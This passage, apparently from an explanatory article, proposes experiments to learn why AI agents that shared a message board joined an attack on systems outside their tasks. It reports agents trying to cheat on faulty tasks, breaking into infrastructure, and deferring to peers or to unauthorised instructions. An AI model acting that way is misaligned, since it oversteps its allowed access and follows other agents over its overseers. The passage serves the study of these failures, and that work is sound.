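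For most of these models, a group did far worse than one member would have done with the same information. The agents either didn't share what only they knew or went along with the apparent consensus. This is good evidence that interaction can damage judgement. But it concerns mistakes, and an agent that goes along with others on a hiring decision might still refuse to break into a company.

Agents also differ in how well they handle unreliable peers. Anthropic had an agent choose routes based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody had warned the agents that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models after the attack and is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

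### The comparison that would separate the accounts

The decisive experiment would give the same agents the same tasks with and without a shared channel. The quantity of interest is the difference in the share of agents that try to break into a system outside their task:

effect of the channel = P(attempt with a channel) − P(attempt without one).

Counting attempts rather than successes separates willingness from ability, because a group may succeed more often by pooling what its members discover. The researchers would use dummy targets in a sealed environment and keep the model, the time limit and the computing budget the same.

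Changing the tasks and the training as well would help to tell the explanations apart. In simplified form, each predicts a different pattern of change in the share of agents that make an attempt:

| Main explanation | Remove the channel | Make the tasks solvable | Remove subagent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group changed its members | Large fall | Smaller fall | Little change |
| The agents were already inclined to cheat | Little change | Smaller fall | Little change |
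| Training made the agents defer | Large fall | Smaller fall | Large fall |
| Faulty tasks and weak isolation were enough | Little change | Large fall | Little change |

The researchers would have to assign agents to the channel at random. If agents have to find it themselves, as they did at OpenAI, those that use it will again be the ones that were already looking for a way to cheat.

A further comparison could separate the effect of information from the effect of peer pressure. Some agents would receive a fixed file of other agents' technical discoveries, with no sign that anyone was using them. Others would see only messages from peers who had joined an attack, with no technical help. If the file alone produced as many attempts as a live board, access to a method would be the better explanation. If the messages alone produced as many, agents would be treating their peers' behaviour as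 permission.

Such an experiment needs many separate groups, not just many agents, because agents on one board influence one another. For groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of agents, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for no more alike than chance to 1 for identical. With ten groups of 100 agents and a ρ of 0.5, 1,000 agents are worth only about 20 independent ones.

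The closest existing attempt is ROGUE-AI's replication of the opening of the Hugging Face incident. It measured only whether agents posted requests for help, so it could not show whether a board makes agents more willing to attack.

Developers' routine tests don't fill the gap. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in their published model reports: Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of ability for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI has the most obvious starting point because it already has an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It could run that evaluation again, giving some agents a shared channel and others none. The model behind most of the attack is in quarantine, so the results would apply to related models rather than to the model itself.

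OpenAI could also learn from records it may already have. Its agents included exact duplicates, with the same model and the same task, and some of them probably never found the board. OpenAI could compare how often duplicates tried to reach outside systems, depending on whether they had found the board. This would be less reliable than a random assignment, since the duplicates that found the board may have searched harder. Looking only at what agents did before they first read a message would reduce this problem and give an estimate of how they behaved when they still believed they were alone.
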